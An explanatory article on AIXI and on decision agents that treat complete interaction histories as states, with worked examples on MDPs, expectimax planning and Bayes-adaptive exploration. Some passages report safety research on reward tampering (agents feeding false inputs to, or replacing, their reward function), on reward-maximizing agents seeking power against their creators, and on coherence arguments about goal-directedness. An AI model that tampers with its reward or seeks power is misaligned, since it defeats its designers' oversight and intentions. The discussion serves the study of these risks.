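# Complete interaction histories as the state space of a decision agent: AIXI and its alternatives

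## Agents, environments, histories and states

A decision agent, such as a chess program or a warehouse robot, repeatedly chooses an action and receives something back from the world. It can base each choice on the present state of the world, as a chess program does when it evaluates the board, or on its complete history, meaning everything it has done and perceived since it started. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, uses the complete history. It treats every possible history as a separate state, and before each action it weighs all the ways its own history could continue. Most working agents use methods that require much less computation. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how an agent can learn from rewards by trial and error, disagree about which design makes sense.

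### The cycle of action and percept

Time is divided into numbered cycles. In cycle t the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a robot as an example. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data packets it sends over a network. Its observations are the readings of its cameras and other sensors. The reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. Although the physical world changes continuously, discrete cycles suit the robot because its electronics run at fixed frequencies.

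The agent and environment affect each other only through actions and percepts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes them as two machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, the environment writes percepts on the other, and each machine has a work tape that the other cannot read. Leike considers this "dualistic" model accurate for a program that plays chess or video games but often false for an agent in the real world, because such an agent is part of the world it acts on.

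The history at the start of cycle t is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far:

hₜ = a₁e₁ a₂e₂ … aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁

The interaction history starts empty and grows by one action and one percept per cycle. It contains past rewards because each percept includes a reward.

A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each action a after each history h. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each percept e after history h and action a. Both probabilities can depend on any part of the history, so an environment may respond to something the agent did ten thousand cycles earlier.

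A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses, each given what came before. Suppose an agent with two buttons presses the left one with probability 1/2, and the environment then gives a reward with probability 4/5. After that reward, the agent presses left again with probability 3/4, and the environment gives another reward with probability 1/3. The history "left, reward, left, reward" then has probability 1/2 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/10.

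Hutter notes that the probabilities in an environment can represent either randomness in the world itself or the agent's partial information about a world that follows a fixed course. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and an environment can combine the two.

### Value, discounting and horizon

The agent's aim is a large total of future rewards. Over an endless future that total can be infinite, and then it no longer helps in comparing policies. The usual remedy is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the most common form, geometric discounting, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discounted total from cycle t onwards is the return:

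Rₜ = (1 − γ)(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

The factor 1 − γ keeps the return between 0 and 1 as long as each reward is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred cycles from now counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

The value of a policy π after history h, written Vπ(h), is the return the agent can expect if it follows π from then on. This value also depends on the environment. The action-value Qπ(h, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows π. The optimal value V⋆(h) is the highest that any policy can reach, and an optimal policy reaches it after every history. Leike lists mild conditions under which such a policy always exists: bounded rewards, finitely many possible actions and percepts, and discount weights with a finite sum.

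The horizon is the number of future cycles whose rewards the agent considers. An agent with a horizon of one is greedy, meaning it takes the action with the highest expected next reward.

Geometric discounting gives some weight to every future reward, so how far ahead an agent looks is described by an effective horizon. This is the smallest number of cycles H such that all rewards from H cycles ahead onwards carry at most a small share ε of the total weight. With discount factor γ, those rewards carry a share of γ^H. If ε is 1 per cent, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the effective horizon from 44 cycles to 459, so a small change in γ can make a short-sighted agent fairly patient.

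### States, and the assumptions that come with them

Almost all practical agents use a state, which is a summary of the past, instead of reasoning over complete histories. A summary is a Markov state if, once the agent knows it and its own next action, the rest of the history does not help predict the future.

The board in a chess game is almost a Markov state, because a player who arrives halfway through can pick a good move without knowing how the pieces got there. But the right to castle depends on whether the king and rook have moved before, and a draw by repetition depends on earlier positions. The board together with a record of those facts is a Markov state.

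A Markov decision process, or MDP, is an environment in which the agent observes the Markov state in every cycle. In symbols, ν(e | h, a) = ν(e | o, a), where o is the last observation in h. The simplest case has just one state, as in a row of slot machines where the chance of a payout depends only on which lever the player pulls.

One frame of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Leike reports that most Atari 2600 games become MDPs once the last four frames count as a single observation. The state space is still huge, because the console's 128 bytes of memory allow up to 256^128 states, though a game can never reach most of them.

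In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov state exists but the agent does not see it directly. The hidden state changes with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action, and each percept gives the agent more or less information about it. Leike gives the example of a trip to the supermarket. Shoppers in the aisle cannot see what is missing at home, so a policy that uses only the present observation fails. They have to remember what they meant to buy or bring a list.

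An MDP is fully observable by definition. The agent can see everything relevant, so it needs no memory to act optimally. This is true of the chessboard with its slip of paper but not of the supermarket. People usually make two further assumptions about MDPs.

Stationarity means that the rules do not change over time, so the same state and action always lead to the same probabilities. A fair die is stationary, but a railway is not, and a commuter who learned in spring that the 8:10 train is punctual may be wrong in autumn, after the company has changed the timetable. A rule defined over complete histories can account for such changes without special provision, because the length of the history gives the number of cycles that have passed.

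Leike summarizes ergodicity as the condition that the agent can recover from any mistake. Atari games also meet this condition, because a player who loses can start the same game over. It fails for a robot that can drive off a cliff, because after the fall the robot can't try again or learn from the mistake.

The formal condition is stricter than the gloss. In an ergodic process, the agent gets from any state to any other in a finite expected number of cycles, whatever policy it follows. A weaker condition, which Leike calls weak communication, requires only that for each pair of states, some policy leads from the first to the second. This is closer to what people ordinarily mean by being able to recover, but the cliff violates both conditions.

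Learning algorithms for MDPs typically depend on these assumptions. They rely on visiting every state many times, which makes sense only if the agent can return to each state and finds the same rules when it does. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that agents meant to succeed across a vast range of environments cannot rely on the Markov property, and that guarantees of optimality or convergence then become hard to prove.

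AIXI starts by treating each complete history as a state. Formally, this turns any environment into a process with Markov states, because each state includes the whole past. Hutter points out that this removes the need to assume stationarity, the Markov property or full access to the environment. Using complete histories as states also means that no state ever occurs twice.

### The universal mixture and AIXI

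An agent that knows its environment only has to plan. Aslanides notes in *AIXIjs* that unlimited computing power makes optimal play trivial in a game like chess, because the machine can follow every line of play to the end. An agent in an unknown environment can't work out which environment it is in by computation alone, so it needs a starting belief about which environments are likely.

The universal mixture supplies one. Take every program that a general-purpose computer could run, feed each one the actions a₁ … aₜ, and keep the programs that reproduce exactly the percepts e₁ … eₜ. Each surviving program gets the weight 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and the sum of these weights is the probability ξ that the mixture gives to the percepts:

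ξ(e₁ … eₜ | a₁ … aₜ) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that turn a₁ … aₜ into e₁ … eₜ

The definition amounts to a weighted average of all computable environments. A program of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1024 and one of 30 bits about a billionth, so simple explanations dominate until the evidence contradicts them. Say a lamp has flashed after each of twenty button presses. "It always flashes" and "it flashes twenty times and then stops" both fit the record, but the program for the second hypothesis is longer because it has to contain the number twenty. The mixture therefore assigns a higher probability to another flash than to no flash, but rules out neither. Ray Solomonoff devised the scheme in the 1960s for predicting sequences, where the predictor only observes, and Hutter extended it to agents that act.

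AIXI is the agent that in every cycle takes the action with the highest expected total future reward under the universal mixture, given its complete history and assuming that it will keep choosing actions this way.

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, under the name AIξ, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which called it "uncomputable or, at best, approximable". It is a mathematical definition, and no computer can run it. It is meant to answer a question that Aslanides puts informally: what would rational behaviour be, with minimal assumptions about the environment, if computation were no obstacle?

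The remaining assumption is that the environment is computable, meaning that some program could generate its responses or their probabilities. Leike considers this a weak assumption because current physical theories are computable and nothing suggests that the universe is not.

Researchers disagree about how much such a definition is worth in practice. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Hutter, treats AIXI as the best understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. It stresses that AIXI covers far more environments than frameworks that assume stationarity, ergodicity or Markov states. It also admits that practical algorithms that scale are still lacking, and compares the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough by itself to build a combustion engine. Leike, who wrote his thesis under Hutter, advises reading AIXI as a description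 of strong AI with the details left out, not as a building plan. That seems the fairer way to judge it. Its interesting claim, that complete histories are the right thing for an agent to reason about, could hold even though nobody will ever run AIXI.

### Four designs and what divides them

Hutter's AIXI keeps the complete history and plans over the whole tree of its possible continuations. The other three designs each give up some part of this.

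One alternative to AIXI compresses histories into states. Many different histories call for the same action, so a good map from histories to a small set of states could turn an unmanageable problem into an ordinary MDP. Hutter, who also proposed AIXI, started this line of work under the name feature reinforcement learning. Researchers hope to find a summary that keeps everything the agent needs.

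An agent with a fixed-size memory keeps an agent state, which it updates in each cycle from the old state, its latest action and the new percept. This design accepts the loss of some useful information. It is mainly found in continual reinforcement learning, the study of agents that should never stop learning. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the MDP formalism and the search for an optimal policy work against continual learning. *Position* (2026) likewise starts from histories and defines the state as the agent's own compression of its history. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) studies agents that are computations inside the world they face, whereas AIXI's model gives the agent and its environment separate tapes.

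The last design, Kim and Lee's agent, still uses the history but has no model of its environment and does not search through simulated futures. It learns to predict its own return for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it occasionally picks one at random.

The designs differ on four questions. How far ahead should an agent look, and do the benefits of looking further outweigh the drawbacks? How much computation does planning over histories take, and can any approximation reduce it enough for a real machine? Can an agent learn at all if it never encounters the same state twice? And can a finite machine inside the world it is trying to predict have a complete history of its own interactions?

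## The case for treating the complete history as the state

Planning in an MDP rests on an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman published in the 1950s. The value of a state is the most that any action can bring from there, counting both the next reward and the value of the state that follows:

V(s) = max over a of the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [r + V(s′)]

Here s′ is a possible next state, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to it, and r is the reward for that transition. Hutter keeps this equation but changes what counts as a state.

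### Histories in Bellman's equation

The complete history h takes the place of the state s, and the environment's probabilities for the next percept take the place of the transition probabilities. This works because the history, the action and the percept together leave only one possible next history. It is hae, the old history with the new action and percept added at the end. The equation becomes:

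V(h) = max over a of the sum over e of P(e | h, a) × [r + V(hae)]

The reward r is now part of the percept e. Hutter gives the agent a finite lifetime of m cycles and adds up its rewards without discounting. V is therefore zero after cycle m, and each earlier value can be computed from the later ones. In each cycle the agent takes the action with the largest sum. Since V(hae) contains another maximum and another sum, the equation expands into a tree of possible futures.

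Hutter finds the recursive form a little forced and calls it "pseudo-recursive". An MDP with ten states gives ten equations with ten unknown values. The same values appear on both sides, so a computer can start from a guess and improve it by applying the equations repeatedly. With histories, each value on the right belongs to a history one cycle longer than the one on the left, so the calculation never returns to a value it has already used. Hutter prefers to write the full expression as alternating maxima and sums.

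### Why a history is always a Markov state

A state is Markov if, once it is known, the rest of the past adds nothing to predictions of the future. The complete history meets this condition because it leaves out none of the past. The history at cycle 50, for example, includes the history at every earlier cycle, so anyone who knows the present state also knows all the previous ones.

That completes the proof, which holds for any environment, however erratic. It is also a bit of a trick, because the state includes the entire past. The Markov property normally means that most of the past no longer matters, but here it doesn't imply that, so even an extremely complicated environment can have Markov states in this sense.

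Full observability is unnecessary for a related reason. Even in a POMDP, the agent can see its own history. The history of the shopper in the supermarket includes this morning, when the fridge door was open. P(e | h, a) averages over the possible hidden states, weighting each by its probability given the history, so the hidden state does not appear in the equation.

Stationarity drops out because a history cannot come up again, so there is no second occasion on which its probabilities could differ.

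The reward can also depend on the whole past. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* lets it be any probabilistic function of the complete history and treats this as the case with no assumptions. His earlier paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, lists what learning algorithms usually assume about their environment: the Markov property, known transition probabilities, observability, and similarity relations between states. It presents a time-limited version of AIXI as the first algorithm that can generalize without any of these assumptions.

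"Zero assumptions" is a slight exaggeration. Hutter requires finitely many actions, so that a best one exists, and either finitely many percepts or bounded rewards, so that the averages exist. He also assumes a finite horizon to avoid "various technical and philosophical problems". These conditions are mild. Unlike the Markov property and stationarity, they concern the agent's interface with the world and how its performance is scored, not how the world works.

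Hutter also points out that an agent with a deterministic policy could leave its own actions out of the record, because it can work them out from the percepts.

### A light and a corridor

A small task shows what an agent gains from using its complete history as the state. In cycle 1, a light points left or right with equal chance. In cycles 2, 3 and 4, the agent sees the same stretch of corridor each time. In cycle 5, it has to turn by pressing a left or right button, and it receives a reward of 1 if it turns the way the light pointed and 0 if it doesn't. Pressing the buttons before cycle 5 has no effect.

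An agent whose policy uses only the current observation sees only "corridor" when it has to turn. If it turns left with probability p, it earns the reward with probability p when the light pointed left and 1 − p when the light pointed right. Its expected reward is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 0.5 for every p, so neither randomizing nor practice can improve it.

A policy on histories can turn the way the light pointed, and it earns 1 every time. The recursion finds this policy by working backwards. After "light left, corridor, corridor, corridor", the left button brings 1 and the right button 0, so the value of that history is 1. The history that starts with the right-hand light also has value 1, because there the right button brings 1. The corridor brings no rewards, so the value stays at 1 back to the moment the light comes on, and before that it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.

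The agent with a history chooses the best action in each case and then averages over the cases, while the agent with only the current observation averages first and then chooses one action for all of them. The average of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. So if the agent knows the probabilities and computation is unlimited, additional history either helps or makes no difference. This is the strongest argument for the design, and it does not depend on AIXI.

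A window over the last few observations is a common compromise, as with the four frames in Atari games. Four observations would be enough here too, since the fourth one back is the light. If the corridor were one cycle longer, the agent would be back to 0.5, and a long enough corridor has the same effect with any fixed window.

A designer who knew about the light could have the agent store much less than its complete history. By cycle 5 the agent has pressed one of two buttons four times and has seen one of two lights, so it could have any of 32 histories, but it needs only one bit of that information. Hutter's argument is meant for an agent whose designer does not know in advance which bit the agent will need.

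### The past as evidence about the rules

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the environment's probabilities. An agent that doesn't know them has another reason to keep its history, even if the environment has almost no state.

Suppose someone playing a single slot machine knows that its chance of paying out is fixed at either 9/10 or 1/10 and considers both equally likely. The probability that the first pull pays is then 1/2. After one payout, the player should consider 9/10 nine times as likely as 1/10, so the probability that the next pull pays is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the first pull doesn't pay, that probability is 0.18. The right prediction depends on what happened before, even though the machine hasn't changed.

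Hutter defines the value of a policy after a history as an average over all the environments that could have produced that history, weighted by their prior probabilities. Each new percept removes some environments from the average. AIXI takes the same kind of average using the universal mixture.

The slot machine player needs only two numbers, the count of pulls and the count of payouts. When an agent considers every computable environment, no such short summary exists in general, because any detail of the past may distinguish two programs. AIXI's universal mixture therefore seems to leave little alternative to using complete histories as states.

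Hutter discusses independent episodes, such as the games in a long chess series. An agent that knows the rules and how likely the opponent is to make each move can forget all the earlier games, because its best move depends only on the history of the current one. An agent that does not know the opponent should remember them, because how the opponent answered a gambit last week is evidence about how the opponent will answer it today.

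### States that never recur

The drawback, which Hutter states in the same passage, is that every state occurs at most once in the agent's life, because histories only get longer. Even if the world returned exactly to an earlier condition, the agent would be in a new state, since its history would also include the interactions in between.

Hutter has in mind an agent at least as intelligent and complex as a human being, which might receive images from a video camera and display images on a monitor. He suggests that one action and one percept together take up about 2^16 bits, or 8 kilobytes. There are then 2^65536 possible action-percept pairs, a number with almost 20,000 digits. The agent's lifetime is about 2^32 (roughly 4.3 billion) cycles, or 136 years at one cycle per second.

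Such an agent can never try every action or receive every percept. Hutter concludes that even a single action or percept will usually occur only once in its life. Using complete histories as states is therefore only part of the reason that states don't repeat. An agent that treated the latest camera image as its state would have almost the same problem, since no two images from a real camera agree in every pixel. Practical systems avoid this by treating similar images alike.

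Hutter writes that there is no "(obvious) universal similarity relation" on histories in general, and infers that an effective reduction of their number is impossible. In the corridor task, the histories "light left, corridor, corridor, corridor" and "light right, corridor, corridor, corridor" agree in three observations out of four but call for opposite turns. Two histories with quite different button presses along the way can call for the same turn. Grouping histories by how much they have in common would therefore group them the wrong way. In another task, only the button presses might matter, and not the light.

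A good measure of similarity thus depends on the environment, which the agent does not know. The word "obvious" leaves open the possibility of finding one, though, and Hutter later pursued this in his work on compressing histories into states. The passage establishes only that nobody can fix one measure in advance for all environments, so "impossible" seems too strong.

Hutter notes that an agent who already knows the probabilities can, in principle, compute its best action even though states never recur, provided that actions, percepts and lifetime are all finite. Non-recurrence becomes a problem when the agent has to learn, because the usual algorithms learn about a state by revisiting it.

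### Goals that depend on the whole course of events

If states are histories, a goal can refer to anything that has happened. It can therefore distinguish an unbroken vase from a perfect replacement, or a kept promise from a broken one that led to the same result, which a goal defined on the present condition of the world cannot do.

AIXI in its original form makes limited use of this, because it only adds up rewards that come from outside. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Hutter (December 2025), instead assigns a utility to every possible interaction history and has the agent maximize expected utility under the universal mixture. The percepts then need not contain rewards. The discounted sum of rewards is one such utility function. Another is that of Laurent Orseau's "knowledge-seeking" agents, which explore because they value surprise.

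One motive is safety. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that an AIXI that maximizes rewards would arguably seek power, even if that harmed its creators, whatever rewards they gave it. A user-specified utility function at least allows for other aims.

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it in cycle t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, with no discounting. Waiting one more cycle before pressing is always better, but an agent that never presses gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Continuity means that, for any margin of error, a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to within that margin. The button's utility function is not continuous, because after any number of cycles without a press, the final utility could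 still be 0 or almost 1. Discounted rewards do give a continuous utility function, because everything after a distant cycle adds very little to the total.

Histories that break off pose a less expected problem. Some programs in the universal mixture stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can filter them all out in advance. Anyone who assigns utilities to histories must therefore decide what utility to give an unfinished one. Researchers commonly interpret the end of the percepts as the agent's death, so the agent keeps the reward it has already received and gets no more. Wyeth and Hutter instead interpret the missing probability as ignorance about how the history continues, and the agent then assumes the worst continuation.

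If rewards are never negative and can be zero, both readings of the incomplete probabilities give the same value, because the worst continuation is zero reward for ever. Otherwise they can differ. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with a safe button that gives a reward of 1 and a risky one that gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time. The reward in cycle t has the weight 2^(−t). If the end means death, always pressing the safe button has value 1 and always pressing the risky one has value 2/3, so the agent should press the safe button. If the end means ignorance of what follows, the risky policy has value 4/3, because no reward in this environment is below 1, even in the worst continuation. The agent should then press the risky button.

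Defining goals over histories can also help prevent cheating. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) deals with agents that feed false inputs to their reward function instead of doing the task. The full history shows exactly which deterministic policy the agent has followed so far, so a reward function with access to it can give reward only as long as the agent sticks to a policy that does the task. In the paper's example, an agent that should gather diamonds is rewarded only if it takes one step up, then steps to the right, and then stops.

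That prevents this kind of cheating, but it requires the designer to know the solution beforehand, which removes most of the reason for having an intelligent agent. According to the paper, designers want a reward function that recognizes a finished task and an agent that works out how to complete it. The method also does not help in general if the agent replaces the reward function itself, because the old function then no longer determines the reward.

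### The objection that any behaviour fits

For any policy, even a pointless one, some function on histories rewards only that policy. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) uses this to object to a popular argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, an agent that violates the rules of expected utility theory follows a worse strategy than it could, so a very intelligent agent will look like an expected utility maximizer, and such maximizers are dangerous.

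Shah shows that every policy maximizes some utility function over histories. Given a policy, let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy then scores 1 in every cycle, and no other policy does as well. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function of this kind. Shah, who notes that others had used the construction before, concludes that we can't rule out any behaviour or learn anything about an agent's goals from the fact that it maximizes some utility function.

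The construction needs a small change if interactions can end. A robot that scores a point for each twitch might score more by pausing to plug itself in, since it could then twitch for longer. To make constant twitching optimal, the score has to stay at zero permanently after the first departure from the policy, as it does in the diamond example. The continuity condition does not exclude such functions either, because a discounted sum of these scores is continuous.

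Using complete histories makes this problem worse but doesn't create it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that in any MDP, every policy is optimal for some reward function. Such a function can penalize only the actions that the policy never takes, which requires rewards that depend on actions but no memory of the past. But in a small environment with four deterministic policies, the paper finds that MDP reward functions can produce only six of twelve strict rankings of those policies. Complete histories remove that restriction if the environment is deterministic and the four policies lead to four different histories, because a utility function can then assign those histories any four numbers.

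Shah agrees that utility theory has more content when it concerns states of the world at a given moment. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) shows, for example, that when rewards attach to states, some actions are optimal for more reward functions than others. Suppose the left door leads to one room and the right door to a hall with two rooms, and the agent stays forever in the room it picks. If each room gets a random reward, going right is optimal for a very patient agent with probability 2/3, since each of the three rooms is equally likely to be the best.

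If random utilities are attached to complete histories instead, the tendency to keep options open disappears. The agent goes on pressing its two buttons after it has settled in a room, and each sequence of presses is a different history. Over ten cycles, 512 histories begin with the left door and 512 with the right, so each door is best with probability 1/2. Whether we should expect an arbitrary intelligent agent to seek power therefore depends heavily on whether its goals are more like functions of states or functions of histories. Shah sees no reason to assume states, and adds that functions of states cannot capture everything people care about.

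Most replies accept the argument's logic but dispute its importance. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence Arguments Do Not Imply Goal Directed Behavior* (2019) calls the argument technically sound but claims it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) replies that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some behaviour more probable.

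Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and pays a penny for each swap, can end up with the same cup of tea and three pennies fewer. A utility function on histories can rationalize this by giving the highest value to cycling through the drinks. But a training process that scores the agent by the money it has left will tend to remove the habit. This prediction seems right for many real systems, but it relies on how people build and train them, and Shah accepts arguments of that sort. He agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, and claims only that intelligence by itself does not imply goals.

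The dispute has since widened to models of people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists Shah among the critics of the assumption that a reward or utility function describes people's preferences well.

This criticism applies less to AIXI. Shah concedes that an agent that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, since a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. AIXI has such a function by definition. Simplicity excludes a policy that consists of a giant table of random actions, but it is an imperfect filter, because a function that rewards constant twitching and gives nothing after the first lapse is also short.

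The objection does count against replacing rewards with utilities on histories. When rewards are part of the percepts, an observer can see them too, and can tell when an agent fails to collect them. An observer who can choose the utility function afterwards can justify anything the agent did, so the function must be specified before the agent starts to act.

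## The case for planning over the whole tree of futures

Written out in full up to the last cycle m, the recursion for V(h) becomes a single formula. In cycle t, after history h, the agent takes the action aₜ that attains the outermost maximum in

max over aₜ of the sum over eₜ of … max over aₘ of the sum over eₘ of [(rₜ + … + rₘ) × P(eₜ … eₘ | h, aₜ … aₘ)]

This is the expectimax formula. The possible futures form a tree that branches at every action and every percept, and each path through it has a total reward and a probability. Aslanides describes expectimax as a generalization of minimax, the classic method for games like chess. A minimax player assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply, while an expectimax player averages over the possible replies. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) gives the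 recursion and the long formula side by side, and gets AIXI by replacing P with the universal mixture.

### A tree with two levels

Suppose a delivery robot has two cycles left. In the first, it can either deliver a small parcel for a reward of 0.4 or phone the depot for no reward. A large parcel worth 1 is waiting at the north or south gate, with equal chance, and the depot staff know which gate. In the second cycle, the robot drives to one gate and earns the 1 only if the parcel is there.

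The calculation starts at the ends of the tree. If the robot has phoned and heard "north", the north gate gives a reward of 1 and the south gate 0, so the best action gives 1. If it has heard "south", the rewards are reversed and the best action still gives 1. Phoning is therefore worth 0 + 1 = 1. If the robot has delivered the small parcel instead, it has to guess the gate, and either choice gives 0.5 on average. Delivering the small parcel is therefore worth 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the robot should phone.

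Hutter insists that the averaging and maximizing follow chronological order, because each action can depend on earlier percepts but not later ones. The robot could get this wrong in two ways. If it put all the maximizing outside the averaging, it would pick a fixed sequence of actions. "Phone, then north" earns 0.5 and "deliver, then north" earns 0.9, so it would deliver, because the depot's answer is useless to a robot that can't react to it. If it put all the averaging outside the maximizing, it would in effect choose its actions after learning where the parcel was. Delivering would then seem to be worth 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the robot would again deliver, but it wouldn't know which gate to drive to.

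### The past is fixed

The history h appears in the formula only as a condition. The agent does not maximize over earlier actions or average over earlier percepts, because it already knows what they were. Hutter puts dots over the symbols for actual past actions and percepts to distinguish them from the variables in the tree. Each new percept removes some environments from the average, and each action taken removes the policies that would have acted differently.

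Once the robot has phoned and heard "north", it optimizes only what follows. The branch for "south" and the 0.4 for the small parcel no longer affect the calculation.

This raises the question of whether an agent that recalculates in every cycle will keep to its original plan. Hutter defines the optimal agent in two ways. In one version, the agent compares complete policies before the first cycle and then follows the best one to the end. In the other, it recomputes the expectimax formula in every cycle from its actual history. He proves that for a fixed lifetime m, the two versions take the same actions.

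A policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal after any history that can occur. If it prescribed an inferior continuation after one of these histories, replacing that continuation with a better one would raise the expected total, so the original policy could not have been optimal. This argument requires a fixed final cycle. If the agent always looks the same number of cycles ahead, the final cycle moves later at each step, and the plan it makes now can differ from the one it makes in the next cycle.

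A policy covers every history, so it can include "phone, then drive to the gate the depot names", which no fixed list of actions can express. The theorem also means that the agent does not need to store its plan, because it can always recompute the rest.

### Chess and the next reward

Hutter's example against greedy choice is a series of chess games. Each cycle is one move, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only at the end of a game that it has won without making an illegal move. An agent that maximizes all its future rewards tries to win as many games as possible in as little time as possible. A finite lookahead gives the same performance if it is much longer than a typical game.

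A greedy agent with these rewards has no basis for choosing a move in most positions, since almost no move wins immediately. Hutter considers rewarding the agent more often, for the pieces on the board, and concludes that a greedy agent would still play very badly. It would take a pawn even if this allowed the opponent to trap its queen two moves later.

He also proves that the expectimax agent plays minimax if its opponent plays a perfect minimax strategy and the agent knows this. Against a weaker opponent, the agent can do better than minimax because its averages include the opponent's likely mistakes, which it can then exploit. A strict minimax player assumes that the opponent won't make any.

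Chess rewards planning because moves change the board. Planning can also pay when actions change nothing in the world at all.

### A safe action and an unknown one

An agent chooses between two actions in every cycle. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.6. The unknown action either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the agent considers the two equally likely. With two cycles left, its options are as follows.

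| Plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 1.2 |
| Safe, unknown | 1.1 |
| Unknown, safe | 1.1 |
| Unknown, unknown | 1.0 |
| Unknown, then unknown again if it paid 1 and safe if it paid 0 | 1.3 |

A greedy agent compares 0.6 with 0.5 and takes the safe action. It learns nothing from this, so it makes the same choice in the next cycle and earns 1.2 in total. The best fixed sequence also earns 1.2. The full tree includes the plan in the last row, which earns 1 + 1 in half the cases and 0 + 0.6 in the other half, or 1.3 on average.

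Over m cycles, the agent that tries the unknown action first receives a total reward of m if that action is rewarded and 0.6(m − 1) if it isn't. The average is 0.8m − 0.3, compared with 0.6m for greedy choice. With ten cycles that is 7.7 against 6, and with a hundred it is 79.7 against 60. An agent that knew from the start whether the unknown action is rewarded would average 0.8m, so not knowing lowers the planning agent's average total by 0.3 for any number of cycles.

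Trying the unknown action lowers the expected reward in the first cycle from 0.6 to 0.5, but raises it in every later cycle from 0.6 to 0.8. This later gain is the value of information, and the agent benefits only if it has cycles left in which to use what it learns. With one cycle left, planning over the whole tree also selects the safe action. If the agent thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that the unknown action was the better one, one trial would still be worthwhile with 14 or more cycles left.

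The world in this example has one state, because the same two actions are available on the same terms in every cycle. A policy that depends only on the state of the world has to treat every cycle alike, so it can't average more than 0.6 per cycle. As with the single slot machine, the agent's knowledge is all that changes, and only the history records it.

Exploration therefore needs no separate rule. The tree already contains the branches where the agent learns something and then acts on it, and the ordinary calculation includes their higher value. In his early paper on AIXI, Hutter went further and expected most if not all problems of balancing exploration against exploitation to disappear, given a long enough horizon and a general enough prior. This is true in the example, but whether it holds more widely depends a good deal on discounting and the prior.

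### Bayes-adaptive planning

The same idea has a long history outside the theory of AIXI. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) credits the planning method to Martin (1967) and the modern formulation, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, to Duff (2002). The starting point is an MDP whose transition probabilities the agent doesn't know.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) replaces the state s with a pair (s, h), where h is the history so far. The probability of moving to a new state s′ is averaged over all the transition rules the agent considers possible, with each rule weighted by its probability given h. The new history is h with the action and s′ added. The agent knows the rules of this enlarged process even though it doesn't know those of the original one, so it can plan with the usual methods.

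AIXI's tree has the same structure. The main difference is that AIXI averages over all computable environments, while the average here covers only MDPs. The narrower set allows a much more compact state. When only the transition probabilities are unknown, the order of past events no longer matters, so counts of the observed transitions can replace the history, as Guez and colleagues note.

*Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) notes that such an agent never labels an action as exploring or exploiting. An observer uses those words for actions with uncertain consequences and actions that reliably bring reward. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, likewise describes the optimal policy as weighing both an action's reward and the information it provides, which the agent can use to get more reward later. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* calls the exploration-exploitation dilemma a "pathology"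 of non-Bayesian methods, which is a bit unfair because exact Bayesian planning is infeasible in all but the smallest problems.

Guez and colleagues approximate planning over the full tree by sampling. Their algorithm repeatedly draws one MDP from the agent's current beliefs, simulates one possible future in it, and updates the estimated values along that path. They prove that with enough simulations the estimates come within a chosen precision of the full tree's values, and they confirm this on bandit problems whose optimum they could calculate.

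They also compared the tree search with an algorithm that does have a separate exploration rule, a bonus that depends on how often the agent has visited each part of the task. On the small double-loop task, the tree search scored 387.6 and the bonus algorithm 386. On the larger of two grid tasks, they scored 32.7 and 10. In a maze, the tree search scored 965, the bonus algorithm 185, and the best of the other methods 818. These are only a few benchmarks, but they suggest that reasoning about future knowledge can improve performance even when the agent does it approximately.

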